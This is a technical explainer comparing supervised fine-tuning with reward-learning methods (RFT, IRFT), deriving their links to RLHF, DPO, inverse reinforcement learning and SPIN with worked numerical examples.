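# Reward Learning from Demonstrations as an Alternative to Supervised Fine-Tuning: RFT and IRFT

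## What is supervised fine-tuning, and why learn a reward from the same data?

The usual way to train a language model on example answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce them. Reward learning from demonstrations uses the same examples to infer a scoring function that ranks them highly, then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed two such algorithms as improvements on SFT in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*: Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT) and Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT). Both combine inverse reinforcement learning, an older idea from robotics and route planning, with the mathematics used to train chatbots on human preferences.

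A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution over answers is called the model's policy. Pre-training on web text produces a policy that continues documents plausibly. Following a user's instructions is a different goal, so developers fine-tune the model for it on data that people have prepared.

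Such data come in two forms, demonstrations and preference pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. A good answer advises the student to apologise, give a reasonable explanation and name a new deadline. The prompt and this answer form a demonstration. A preference pair adds a worse answer, which advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it, and a human judgement that the first answer is better.

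### Copying the expert

SFT adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: E[ log π(y|x; θ) ], averaged over demonstrations (x, y)

This amounts to matching the distribution of expert answers. Call that distribution π_E. The standard measure of how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a single prompt,

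KL(π_E‖π) = Σ π_E(y|x) log π_E(y|x) − Σ π_E(y|x) log π(y|x)

The first sum depends only on the experts, so training cannot change it. The second sum is the SFT objective. Maximising the log-probability of demonstrations therefore has the same solution as minimising the KL divergence from the experts' answers to the model's.

Suppose seven out of ten experts give the student the apology and the other three suggest a one-line promise to send the work soon. The ideal SFT policy gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and gives every other answer zero. The apology gets a higher probability only because it is more frequent; the calculation does not measure whether it is better advice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classes SFT as behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a learner treats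 the expert's actions as labels to predict.

### Scoring answers by comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds the missing judgement. It usually starts from an SFT model and has two further steps.

The first step fits a reward model r(x, y), typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Annotators supply only comparisons, so the method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, provides one:

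P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the apology has reward 2 and the brush-off has reward 0, people should choose the apology about 88% of the time. Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

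The second step trains the policy to earn reward without straying too far from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps answers varied, whereas maximising reward alone would lead the policy to give a single top-scoring answer. Developers have commonly maximised the reward minus this penalty with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them and changes the policy in small steps.

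OpenAI's InstructGPT made this pipeline well known. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for a set of about 13,000 training prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers rated the SFT models above GPT-3, the pre-trained model they started from, even when GPT-3 had a well-crafted prompt. They rated the models with the reinforcement-learning stage higher still, and preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

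In the same work, the SFT models began to overfit after one pass over the demonstrations, and the log-probability they gave to held-out demonstrations got worse. Further passes still improved their reward-model scores and human ratings, and the team trained for 16 passes. The log-probability that SFT maximises can therefore get worse on held-out data while people rate the model's outputs more highly.

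SFT is still the first stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, presented in 2026, describes current practice for reasoning models as SFT followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer supplies the score. The paper also gives many cases in which a better SFT score did not lead to a better model after reinforcement learning.

### From reward to policy and back

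The penalised problem has an exact solution, and the rest of the subject leans on it. For one prompt, define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π_r itself. In words, the optimum takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of its reward and rescales.

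Take three possible answers to the student, with invented probabilities and rewards:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Log-ratio to reference at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology with new deadline | 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| One-line promise | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Brush-off | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.14 |

At β = 1 the three weights are 0.20·e² ≈ 1.48, 0.50·e ≈ 1.36 and 0.30, and their sum, Z, is 3.14. The apology's probability more than doubles, but the promise is still almost as likely because its probability under the reference model was 0.50. Halving β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, which raises the apology's probability to almost three quarters.

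The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last column of the table shows the log-ratio in this expression, log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is called the implicit reward. Each value is lower than the original reward by log Z, about 1.14, so the gaps between answers are still 2 between apology and brush-off and 1 between apology and promise. Anyone who has the trained policy and the reference model can therefore work out how much higher the reward is for one answer than for another, without seeing the reward model.

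Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this inversion. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood leaves a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model:

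−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Minimising this loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the largest updates on pairs where the implicit reward is currently higher for the loser. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. The substitution also doesn't restrict which preferences the method can express, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of the implicit form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

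DPO and RLHF can still produce different policies. The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues repeats an example with three answers, where the reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two and gives the third none. The data contain a single preference, for the first answer over the second. RLHF must put all the probability on the first answer. The DPO loss is equally low for policies that move much of the probability to the third answer, about which the data contain no information, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in the pair.

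### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A reward can be estimated from an expert's behaviour as well as from preference pairs. Given only that behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that explains it and a policy that is optimal for that reward, whereas imitation tries to reproduce the behaviour directly.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, including the expert's. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity with a probabilistic model of the expert. Among the distributions over routes that match drivers' average use of road features, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, the method chooses the one with the greatest entropy, which makes no assumptions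 beyond that match. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and those with lower reward are exponentially less likely but never impossible, so the model allows for experts who make mistakes.

Ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation can then find the reward that makes the observed routes most probable. The gradient is the feature count in the expert's routes minus the expected count under the model. If drivers use the interstate more than the model predicts, the reward for interstate miles goes up, and it stops changing when the two counts agree. Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the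 predicted fastest route.

That model assumed a reward that is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, allowed any parameterised reward, including a neural network, and wrote the task as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, and the outer problem chooses the reward parameters that maximise the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under that policy. For weighted-sum rewards, they proved this equivalent to the maximum-entropy formulation. The gradient again contrasts the expert with the model by subtracting the average reward gradient on the policy's behaviour from the average on the expert's. Earlier algorithms solved the inner problem again after every change to the reward, whereas theirs alternates one policy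 step with one reward step. It did well on simulated robots.

The step from robots to chatbots is short on paper. An entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model. Replace the uniform reference with a pre-trained language model, and the inner problem becomes the second step of RLHF, whose solution is π_r. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is then

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

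Training can raise this by increasing the reward of the demonstrated answer or by lowering Z(x), which means lowering the rewards of other answers. A demonstration therefore provides a comparison between the demonstrated answer and every other answer the model might have given. In the student's case, training lowers the reward of the brush-off even though no annotator rejected it.

### The question posed in 2024

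Li and colleagues noted that developers build a reward from preference pairs, explicitly in RLHF or implicitly in DPO, but only train the model to copy demonstrations. Yet the person who wrote the apology for the student was also expressing a view of what a good answer looks like. Li and colleagues therefore asked, "Does building a reward model using the demonstration data benefit the alignment process?"

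Jiaxiang Li, Siliang Zeng and Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota, Chenliang Li and Alfredo Garcia of Texas A&M University, and Hoi-To Wai of the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the paper. Four of the six also wrote the 2022 work on maximum-likelihood IRL. The group presented an early version at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and the NeurIPS (2024) programme lists the full paper as a poster.

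One objection to learning a reward from demonstrations is that they don't identify a worse answer, as preference pairs do, so perhaps only pairs justify the trouble of a reward model. Pairs are also often easier to obtain because, as Sun and van der Schaar observe, people are better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one. Li and colleagues anticipated the objection and countered that IRL had beaten behaviour cloning by a large margin elsewhere in reinforcement learning, partly because it copes better with situations absent from the demonstrations. Those results come mostly from control problems, where an action can have consequences the learner must discover. In text generation, the only immediate consequence of choosing a token is that it is added to the text.

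The practical obstacle to learning a reward from demonstrations was that they contain no rejected answers, which the Bradley–Terry loss requires. RFT and IRFT use answers sampled from the model being trained as the rejected ones. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), published earlier in 2024, had done the same with a different justification.

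## How do RFT and IRFT learn a reward and a policy together?

Li and colleagues reuse the two nested problems of maximum-likelihood IRL, with a KL penalty towards the reference model in place of the entropy bonus. The outer problem looks for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely. Writing φ for the parameters of the reward model:

maximise over φ: E[ log π_φ(y|x) ], averaged over demonstrations (x, y)

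where π_φ is the policy π that maximises E[ r(x, y; φ) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The outer objective is the SFT objective. SFT adjusts the language model's parameters directly, whereas here the optimiser adjusts only the reward, and the policy is the solution of the inner problem for that reward.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. General methods for such problems typically need matrices of second derivatives, which require far too much computation for a language model. The closed-form solution of the inner problem can be used to avoid computing them.

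### Where the rejected answer comes from

Under the closed-form policy, the log-likelihood of a demonstration is log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). As with DPO, the difficulty is computing Z(x), which is a sum over all possible answers.

The derivation of the closed form also shows how to avoid that sum. It rewrote the penalised objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r), so the highest value that any policy can reach is β log Z(x). Dividing by β gives

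log Z(x) = maximum over π of { E[ r(x, ỹ)/β ] − KL(π‖π_ref) }, with ỹ sampled from π

The log-likelihood contains log Z(x) with a minus sign, which turns the maximum into a minimum. Substituting and dropping the constant reference term leaves

maximise over φ, minimise over π: E[ (r(x, y; φ) − r(x, ỹ; φ))/β + KL(π‖π_ref) ]

This is the paper's Lemma 3.1. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, it contains a difference between two rewards, even though the data has only one answer per prompt. The other answer, ỹ, is sampled from the model and enters through Z(x).

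Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to φ gives the direction in which to move the reward:

(1/β) E[ ∇r(x, y; φ) − ∇r(x, ỹ; φ) ], with ỹ sampled from π_φ

The student's email shows the effect. Suppose each of the three answers has its own adjustable reward, all rewards start at zero and β = 1, so that the policy starts out equal to the reference model. The expected change in an answer's reward is then proportional to its share of the demonstrations minus its share of the model's samples. With a step size of 1, two rounds look like this:

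| Answer | Share of demonstrations | Model's probability at the start | Change in reward | Model's probability after one round | Next change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology with new deadline | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 | 0.34 | +0.36 |
| One-line promise | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| Brush-off | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

The promise loses reward because the model gives it half the time, while only three experts in ten wrote it. The changes shrink towards zero as the model's probabilities approach the experts' shares. SFT would also move the probabilities towards those shares.

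A single pair gives a much noisier signal than these averages. If the demonstration happens to be the promise and the model samples the apology, the update raises the reward of the promise and lowers that of the apology. The method always treats the demonstration as the better answer, which the 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues justifies by assuming that the expert data are of high quality. If the model already writes better answers than the demonstrators, the update lowers the reward of those better answers.

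### RFT trains a separate reward model

RFT alternates between the two halves of the minimax problem. Each of its T rounds has three steps:

1. Draw K prompts with their demonstrations, and generate one answer ỹ to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Take K gradient steps on the reward model. Each step raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of the self-generated answer to the same prompt.
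3. Update the policy to the optimum for the new reward.

In theory, the third step uses the closed-form policy. Nobody can compute that policy exactly for text, so Li and colleagues approximated it with PPO, using the trainer in the open-source TRL package. A full round therefore resembles RLHF, except that it pairs demonstrations with the model's own answers instead of using human comparisons.

In principle, RFT differs from RLHF by repeating the reward and policy updates. As the policy improves, its new answers become the rejected ones, and the reward model has to distinguish demonstrations from increasingly good imitations. In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues used only one round (T = 1), training the reward model on the whole dataset and then the policy with PPO. They reported that this was enough to beat SFT with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

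With a single round, every rejected answer comes from the starting model. The reward model learns to distinguish demonstrations from that model's answers, and never trains on the answers the policy produces during PPO. If the policy finds text that the reward model overrates, no later round lowers its reward. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. Li and colleagues therefore ran ordinary RLHF on automatically constructed preference pairs, which leaves the joint learning of reward and policy largely untested.

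Zeng, Hong and other collaborators returned to the alternating version in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), which switches back and forth between training a reward model and training a separate policy model. The 2026 tutorial presents the same scheme as the standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations.

### IRFT reads the reward off the policy

IRFT dispenses with the reward model by using the inversion behind DPO, which writes the reward as β times the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). In the gradient above, the Z(x) terms cancel as they do in DPO, and the factor β cancels against 1/β. What remains is Lemma 3.2:

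gradient = E[ ∇ log(π_φ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − ∇ log(π_φ(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)) ], with ỹ sampled from π_φ

Both terms are gradients of the implicit reward. In the lemma, φ stands for the parameters of a reward, which determine the policy only indirectly. The implementation replaces φ with θ, the language model's parameters. Every quantity in the formula can then be computed from the model's token probabilities, and training needs neither a reward model nor PPO.

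The algorithm is a loop within a loop:

1. At the start of a round, draw K prompts with their demonstrations and generate an answer ỹ to each from the current model.
2. Take K gradient steps. Each step uses the latest parameters to compute the probabilities, but keeps the answers generated at the start of the round.
3. Discard those answers and begin the next round with the updated model.

With K = 1, the procedure follows the lemma exactly because every self-generated answer comes from the current model. With a larger K, the answers used in the last step of a round come from a model that is K − 1 updates old, which biases the gradient estimate. Li and colleagues accept this bias because stopping to generate text at every step is slow, and their convergence theorem allows for it.

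They varied T by splitting the 50,000 demonstrations into chunks. With T = 5, the model answered 10,000 prompts, trained for two passes on those answers and their demonstrations, and then answered the next 10,000. With T = 10, they kept the same chunk size and went through all five chunks twice. They recommend T = 5 as a default.

### Why the loss has a log-sigmoid in it

The gradient in Lemma 3.2 suggests a simple objective, the implicit reward of the demonstration minus that of the self-generated answer ỹ. Maximising it directly fails when the self-generated answers stay fixed for many steps. The log-probability of the demonstration cannot exceed zero, but that of ỹ has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of ỹ from one in a hundred to one in ten billion adds 18.4 to the objective, and cutting it by the same factor again adds another 18.4. An optimiser can therefore keep increasing the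 objective without making the demonstration any more likely.

The runaway comes from optimising against old samples. A run that draws new samples at every step does not have this problem, because an answer that has become very unlikely stops appearing among them. The original log-likelihood does not have it either, since it cannot exceed zero.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) had already described the problem in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, the paper that introduced SPIN. Their remedy, which IRFT adopts, is to pass the difference through a logistic loss. For one pair, with D standing for the implicit reward of the demonstration minus that of the self-generated answer, the loss to minimise is

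−log σ(βD) = log(1 + e^(−βD))

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Li and colleagues use the symbol σ for log(1 + e^(−t)) and then take its logarithm, which would apply the logarithm twice. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues defines σ in the standard way.

This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the pair separates because each pair's contribution to the update is weighted by σ(−βD). At the start of training, D is zero and the weight is 0.5. When βD reaches 2 the weight is about 0.12, and at 5 it is below 0.01. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have almost no influence on the update, and pushing ỹ towards zero probability barely lowers the loss.

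The drawback of the log-sigmoid loss is that its update no longer matches Lemma 3.2, which gives every pair the same weight. The reference model also affects the gradient under this loss, because it helps determine D and therefore each pair's weight. In the lemma, it contributes nothing to the gradient because its probabilities do not depend on the parameters being trained.

A separate reward model has the same problem, because the gap between two rewards can also grow without limit while the policy is held fixed. The tutorial therefore uses the log-sigmoid in the reward step too, which makes the step identical to fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model in which the demonstration is always preferred.

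### SPIN reaches the same loss through a game

Chen and colleagues started from a game between two versions of one language model, not from a reward. The "main player" is a scoring function f that scores the demonstrations higher than answers generated by the previous version of the model, by as large an average margin as possible. The "opponent" is a policy that maximises f minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous version.

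The opponent's problem has the familiar closed-form solution, with the previous model θ_t as the reference: π(y|x; θ_t) · exp(f(x, y)/β), rescaled. Chen and colleagues then restrict f to functions of the form β log[π(y|x; θ)/π(y|x; θ_t)]. Under that restriction the opponent's best policy is π(·|x; θ) itself. One model serves as both the scorer and the generator, and the two moves of the game merge into a single minimisation:

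−log σ( β log[π(y|x; θ)/π(y|x; θ_t)] − β log[π(ỹ|x; θ)/π(ỹ|x; θ_t)] ), with ỹ sampled from π(·|x; θ_t)

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner and the previous model's answer as the loser. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which presents a toolkit for this kind of training, describes the procedure this way. The software copies the initial model as the reference, uses that copy to generate an answer to each prompt, and keeps it frozen while training the policy as in DPO. At the end of the iteration, it overwrites the copy with the trained weights and starts again.

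Chen and colleagues illustrate one iteration with a question about how commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration includes a disclaimer that current data is unavailable and lists buses as historically the most popular choice. The starting model's answer gave figures that were probably made up: 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. After one iteration, the model's answer included a disclaimer that it lacked the latest statistics and described the transport network without percentages. Chen and colleagues call their demonstrations human-annotated, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.

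The theory behind SPIN also shows how much β matters. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the model is flexible enough and training reaches the minimum of the loss, the new policy is proportional to

π(y|x; θ_t) · [π_E(y|x)/π(y|x; θ_t)]^(1/β)

With β = 1, one iteration exactly reproduces the experts' distribution. In the student example, β = 2 moves the model part of the way, to roughly even odds between the apology and the promise. With β = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used in their experiments, the exponent is 10 and the formula overshoots so far that the promise, which 30% of the experts gave, would end up with a probability of about one in 18 million. Two passes over the data at a very low learning rate presumably stop well short of the minimum of the loss, so the model's final distribution depends on the amount of training as well as the loss.

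### How IRFT contains SPIN

With T set to 1 and K set to the total number of training steps, IRFT is the same as SPIN's first iteration, in which the model answers all the prompts once and then trains on those answers. Li and colleagues treat T = 2, with two passes over all the data in each round, as equivalent to SPIN's second iteration. With a larger T and smaller chunks of data, IRFT generates new answers before the model has seen all the data, which SPIN does not do.

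Whether IRFT still matches SPIN after the first round depends on the reference model. SPIN replaces it after every iteration, whereas IRFT as published keeps π_ref fixed. This matters with the log-sigmoid loss, because replacing the reference resets D to zero and every pair's weight to 0.5. It also removes the tie to the original model, so small changes can add up over many iterations. Li and colleagues built on SPIN's code, and their runs may have replaced the reference as well.

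Like DPO, IRFT can move probability to an answer that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the samples. Fresh samples also address this weakness. If such an answer becomes likely, the model will generate it in the next round, and training will then lower its probability too. With T = 1, there is no next round, so this correction cannot happen. Chen and colleagues found that extra passes over the first set of answers soon brought little improvement, while generating a new set improved the model further.

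The two derivations explain the rejected answers differently. Chen and colleagues treat the model's own answers as an opponent's moves, and training continues until the scorer cannot distinguish them from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues need no opponent, because the self-generated answers arise from training a single learner to make the demonstrations likely. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Lemma 3.1 is itself a minimax problem, which the tutorial describes as adversarial training between a reward that separates the two kinds of answer and a policy that imitates the demonstrations.

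The single-learner account adds a reason to generate new answers more often. Lemma 3.2 requires samples from the current model, so generating them only once per iteration, as SPIN does, seems to be a rough approximation made for convenience. Li and colleagues did not expect IRFT to beat SPIN by much, since IRFT includes SPIN. They say one of their main aims is to provide a theoretical foundation for SPIN and similar contrastive methods.

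### What the two methods cost

Li and colleagues compare computational requirements assuming that the reward model and the policy are the same size. "Training memory" here means the memory needed for a model's weights, activations and gradients, and "inference memory" means the memory needed to run the model without training it.

| Method | Peak memory | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Training memory for one model | One SFT run |
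| RFT | Training memory for one model plus inference memory for another | Two SFT runs plus generation |
| IRFT | Training memory for one model | One SFT run plus generation |

"Generation" is the time needed to produce one answer to every training prompt. By this count, RFT needs about the same resources as RLHF, and IRFT needs no more memory than SFT.

These figures are somewhat low. The IRFT loss requires the reference model's probabilities for both answers, so the reference model must either stay in memory or process each batch of answers beforehand. Each IRFT step also computes gradients through two answers where SFT uses one, which roughly doubles the computation if the answers are similar in length. For RFT, PPO usually also trains a critic, a model that estimates how much reward a partly written answer will earn, and the count does not include it.

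Answers can be refreshed more often without generating more of them. With T = 5, the model still generates one answer per prompt in a pass through the data, but in five batches instead of one. The extra time is spent switching between generation and training, and this overhead becomes serious as K approaches 1.

Computing requirements limited which models Li and colleagues could test. They ran RFT only with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, on two Nvidia A100 processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. They also applied IRFT to a 7-billion-parameter model, using eight of the same processors.

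## Does the method optimise anything that supervised fine-tuning does not?

RFT and IRFT share SFT's outer objective, so any advantage over SFT would have to come from limits on which policies the search can reach or from the path that training takes. Li and colleagues argue that IRL generalises better to situations the demonstrations don't cover and keeps some probability on answers nobody demonstrated.

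### Mistakes that build up over an answer

During SFT, a model predicts each token from text that a demonstrator wrote. When it answers a user, it continues its own text. An early mistake can make that text unlike any demonstration, which makes further mistakes more likely. This mismatch between the training data and the inputs in use is a form of distribution shift.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, summarise the older theory behind this worry. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth up to one unit of reward. If a learner that copies the expert goes wrong on a small fraction ε of steps, its total loss can reach roughly εH², because one early mistake can lose the reward from every later step. Online imitation, in which the expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches, can reduce this to linear growth in H if the learner can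 recover from a bad step with little loss of reward.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025) doubt that this reasoning applies to text, because a language model can only add tokens and cannot undo a mistake unless it has some way to backtrack. A model that starts by advising the student to say they were busy can contradict itself in the next sentence, but the bad advice stays in the answer.

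RFT and IRFT also have no expert to show how to continue from the answers they sample from the model. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, a teacher model can assess the text that the student writes. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as a prominent form of online imitation for language models.

Copying may not fail on long answers. Foster and colleagues proved that, with the log-probability loss used in SFT, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with H. Their result assumes that the total reward for an answer has a fixed limit, that the same parameters serve every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert. For an expert who always gives the same answer to a prompt, the expected loss of reward is at most of order R log|Π|/n, where R is the limit on total reward, |Π| is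 the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. Without further assumptions, online imitation cannot improve on this bound. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not worsen as the task got longer. Simplified language experiments gave a similar but less clear result.

A small model copying a much stronger one may be unable to reproduce it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the trained model's squared distance from the expert can then exceed that of the best available model by a factor at least proportional to the sequence length H. An estimator based on minimax optimisation avoids this growth in principle but is impractical to compute. Lemma 3.1 is also a minimax problem, but it only rewrites the likelihood of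 the demonstrations, so it has the same weaknesses as maximum likelihood.

### Three answers and a capped reward

Li and colleagues' other argument is a worked example with one prompt and three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the data contain a single demonstration, y₃. SFT run to its optimum puts all the probability on y₃. For IRL, they restrict the reward to values between 0 and R. The likelihood is highest when y₃ has reward R and the others have reward 0, which gives

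π(y₃) = e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β))

| R/β | Probability of the demonstrated answer | Probability of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |

The softening comes from the cap on the reward, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign that IRL preserves useful knowledge from pre-training. Without the cap, raising the reward of y₃ always raises the likelihood, and the probability approaches 1 as it does under SFT. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because β enters the formula only through R/β, so doubling the reward cancels a doubling of β. SFT with an equivalent limit on the spread of the log-ratios to the reference model would produce the same table. Neither algorithm, as published, caps the reward.

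### With fresh samples, the extra term averages to zero

The main objection to the method is a theorem that Swamy and colleagues call "(Linear) SPIN is SFT". If SPIN draws new samples at every step and uses a linear loss (the difference in implicit rewards, without the log-sigmoid), its expected gradient is the one in Lemma 3.2, which equals the SFT gradient.

The proof takes one line. Since ∇ log π = ∇π/π, the average contribution of the self-generated answers is

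Σ π(ỹ|x) ∇ log π(ỹ|x) = Σ ∇π(ỹ|x) = ∇ Σ π(ỹ|x) = ∇1 = 0

The reference model drops out, as before, and the result holds for any kind of policy. Swamy and colleagues compare the extra term to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every answer, which provides no signal for changing the policy.

Suppose the apology and the one-line promise are the only possible answers to the student. The demonstration is the apology, and the model currently gives it a probability of 0.6. Let the only trainable parameter be the log-odds of the apology. The derivative of the apology's log-probability with respect to this parameter is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the derivative of the promise's log-probability is −0.6.

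| Self-generated answer | Chance of sampling it | Gradient from the demonstration | Gradient from the sample | IRFT gradient (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Promise | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The IRFT gradient averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4, the same as the SFT gradient. The SFT gradient is always 0.4, but the IRFT gradient is either 0 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. In this idealised form, generating answers takes computing time and adds noise.

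### Where the equivalence fails

IRFT as Li and colleagues ran it does not meet the theorem's conditions, since it reuses old samples and applies a log-sigmoid loss. The two-answer case shows how much each change matters. Suppose now that 70% of experts give the apology, the model starts at 60%, and β = 0.1. Each rule below has a point where its average gradient vanishes, except the one that runs away:

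| Training rule | Final probability of the apology |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.70 |
| Linear loss, fresh samples | 0.70 |
| Linear loss, samples from the starting model only | Rises towards 1 |
| Log-sigmoid loss, fresh samples, fixed reference | 0.69 |
| Log-sigmoid loss, samples from the starting model only | 0.99 |

With the linear loss, the average gradient is again the apology's share of the experts' responses minus its share of the samples. With fresh samples, it reaches zero when the model apologises 70% of the time. Old samples keep the apology's share at 60%, so the gradient stays at 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 however far the model has moved, and the apology keeps gaining probability.

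Unlike SFT, the log-sigmoid loss with fresh samples settles at a compromise between the experts and the reference model, because it gives less weight to pairs the model has already separated. At β = 0.1 the effect is tiny, but at β = 1 the apology would settle at 0.65. Old samples reverse the effect and cause the overshoot already described for SPIN.

Real training runs stop well before these end points, so two methods with the same optimum can produce different models if their gradients differ in size and noise. An improvement over SFT may therefore reflect where each run stopped. At the start of a run, while the log-sigmoid loss still weights every pair equally, the expected update points in the same direction as SFT's.

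### Is a good answer easier to recognise than to write?

RFT can also differ from SFT because its reward model may be less flexible than its policy. Swamy and colleagues proved that, for preference data, fitting a reward and then optimising a policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if both models can express the same set of rewards and training solves each stage exactly. Neither the reward model nor samples from the policy can add information about human preferences. In practice, though, the two-stage approach usually does better.

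Their preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. If so, training can find a simple reward from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct training has to search among all policies.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia language models to write summaries, using pairs of summaries ranked by people. The offline and online versions both started from the same SFT model and used the DPO loss. The offline version trained on the ranked pairs. The online version first used those pairs to fit a reward model, which had the same architecture as the policy plus one linear layer. It then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them by reward, and trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate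 was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

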